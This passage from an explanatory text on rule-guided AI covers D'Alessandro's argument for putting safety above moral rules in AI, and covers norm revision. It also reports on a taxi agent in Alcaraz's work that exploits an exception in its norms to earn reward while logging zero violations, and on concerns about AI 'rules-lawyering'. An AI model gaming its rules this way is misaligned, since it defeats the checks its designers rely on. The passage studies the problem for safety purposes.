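### What the norms don't mention

Anything the norms don't forbid counts as permitted, including whatever their writers didn't think of. When Alcaraz's supervisor can't resolve a dispute about whether a norm is in force, it treats the norm as not in force, so it also permits actions that only that norm would forbid.

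D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, considers an AI that has to choose between four actions. Its moral rules rate A as fairly good and B as fairly bad, but don't cover C and D. If it ignores the rules and chooses on some other basis, it won't reliably behave well. If it considers only the actions that the rules cover, it picks A, even though C or D might be much better. An agent under stated norms typically rules out B instead and takes whichever of A, C and D earns the most reward. If the rules omit a serious harm, that action may be the worst of the four. Forbidding everything the rules don't mention, as Scheutz and Little's learner does, avoids this risk but also excludes harmless actions.

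D'Alessandro therefore requires a morally aligned AI to have rules that can evaluate almost any action it might take, strongly guide its behaviour and have a reasonable claim to be called moral. He distinguishes this from safety, which means not unduly harming or endangering people. An abusive chatbot that only a few thick-skinned researchers can talk to is safe but not moral. An AI could also meet all three conditions by following a respectable moral theory and still do great harm. D'Alessandro argues that this is true even of standard versions of deontology, the family of moral theories based on duties and prohibitions, although many of them include strong rules against harming people.

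When morality and safety conflict and a catastrophe is possible, D'Alessandro would put safety first, for four reasons:

- People can usually reverse a safety measure, but not human extinction.
- What is morally best may not be best all things considered, since people also have other reasons to want humanity to continue.
- There may be no objective moral truths for an AI to follow.
- People may owe humanity a loyalty that impartial morality doesn't capture. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without humans, and thought that people would be right to resist them.

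Nobody could be sure that the AI was following the right rules. The rules would have to be correct, the training reliable, and the AI able both to apply the rules and to approximate them where it can't apply them directly. If each condition has a 95 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all four hold is only about 81 percent.

The argument is about powerful AI systems guided by a moral theory, so it applies only partly to a taxi with three traffic rules. A designer can write a norm against catastrophic harm and rank it first, but this requires a label for "catastrophic harm", and under a strict ranking the system could avoid acting at all, like the car that never leaves the garage. D'Alessandro doesn't reject moral rules for machines and accepts that safety need not outweigh every moral goal. In an online discussion, D'Alessandro also agreed that powerful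 AI is prone to unpredictable "rules-lawyering", which would include norm avoidance.

### Reading and changing the rules

The best reply to these objections is that people can read a stated norm and change it. In the taxi's case, the fault lies in a single line:

evening ∧ has passenger → late

A designer who reads this line can see that the exception applies no matter why the taxi is late, and can limit it to taxis that picked up their passenger promptly. Neufeld and van Berkel's narrator makes such a line easier to find by listing the facts and norms behind each decision.

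Changing a norm doesn't always change the agent's behaviour. In Alcaraz's system, an operator can switch a norm on or off after training if the agent was trained with such changes. In one test, random interventions enforced the speed limit despite the exception, and the taxi obeyed it. But the agent can't follow a new or rewritten norm without more training. The ordered bolt's separate Q-tables make updates easier.

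Alcaraz argues that writing norms more carefully is not enough, since flaws such as integer overflows and biased data have often escaped notice in computing. Norm avoidance is especially easy to miss because the usual measure of compliance, the number of violations, stays at zero. Alcaraz discovered that the taxi was waiting by looking at its behavior. A designer could also count how often each exception applies. If a taxi is late on nearly every trip after training but was rarely late before, the exception probably needs attention.

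One round of corrections is also not enough. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, point out that norms and values drift apart as people join or leave a system and change their minds, so the norms need systematic revision. Each revision also gives the agent a new set of permitted behaviours to search for loopholes. Correcting a loophole after the agent has used it is tolerable when the loophole saves a taxi a few points, but too late when the first use does irreversible harm.
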